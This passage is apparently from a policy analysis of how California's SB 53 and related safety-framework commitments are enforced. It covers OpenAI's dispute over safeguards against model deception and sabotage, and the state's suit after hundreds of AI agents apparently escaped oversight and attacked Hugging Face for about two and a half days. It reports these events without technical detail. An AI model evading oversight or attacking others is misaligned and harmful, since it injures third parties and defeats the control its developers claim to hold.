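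The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had then failed to follow its own Preparedness Framework. The framework called for special safeguards at that level to guard against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods). It said the model had not shown this in tests, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

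OpenAI conceded that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the system card. It also admitted having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relying on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the world in completing tasks on its own, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the documents, did not find the wording ambiguous.

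The critics have the stronger argument about procedure. If the framework was unclear, OpenAI could have amended it, published the change and given its reasons, as SB 53 allows. Instead, OpenAI explained the rule in the system card for the model in dispute, which looks too convenient. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the law, because that depends on how a court would read the framework's original sentence. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty appears to have followed.

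The dispute over safeguards also shows why punctual reviews matter. OpenAI knew in February that people were reading an important rule in two ways. Its annual review of the Preparedness Framework was due in April, an obvious opportunity to fix the wording, but the company did not publish a new version.

California has since taken much stronger action against OpenAI on other grounds. In August 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena served on 29 September and added that the state was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with Californian law. A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* noted.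 But it can force a company to hand over records, and records would settle whether OpenAI held its April review.

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that he called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified,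 and pointed to the reports and new safeguards it had produced since the attack.

The suit partly concerns what OpenAI told the public. The state alleges that the company assured people of strict control and constant oversight while missing signs that its agents had escaped. If courts accept that approach, a company that falsely claimed to review its framework every year could face a similar suit, even over a voluntary document. Keeping the promise out of its legal framework would then protect the company less.

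However, Bonta sued after hundreds of AI agents had attacked another company for about two and a half days. A busy prosecutor would be much less likely to sue over a skipped review that hurt nobody. A skipped review is more likely to come up in court as evidence of carelessness after something else has gone wrong.

Other authorities have also begun to act, though none is publicly known to have acted over a review date. Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs. The European Commission can request information from a developer without announcing it, so there may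 be undisclosed inquiries. No EU fine over a late framework assessment or Model Report appears to be public.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack. In September, the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord at the White House promising "robust internal controls". CBS News describes the accord as voluntary, so it gives nobody a new way to enforce a review date.

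SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so the lack of cases over late reviews is not yet good evidence that regulators are ignoring them. The first yearly reviews are due by 1 January 2027 if the year runs from the day the law took effect, as OpenAI assumes. If it runs from the framework's publication, Anthropic's is due in December 2026. In Europe, the first twelve-month assessments came due in August 2026 at the earliest, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could write to every large developer in January 2027 to ask when it carried out its review and who did the work.
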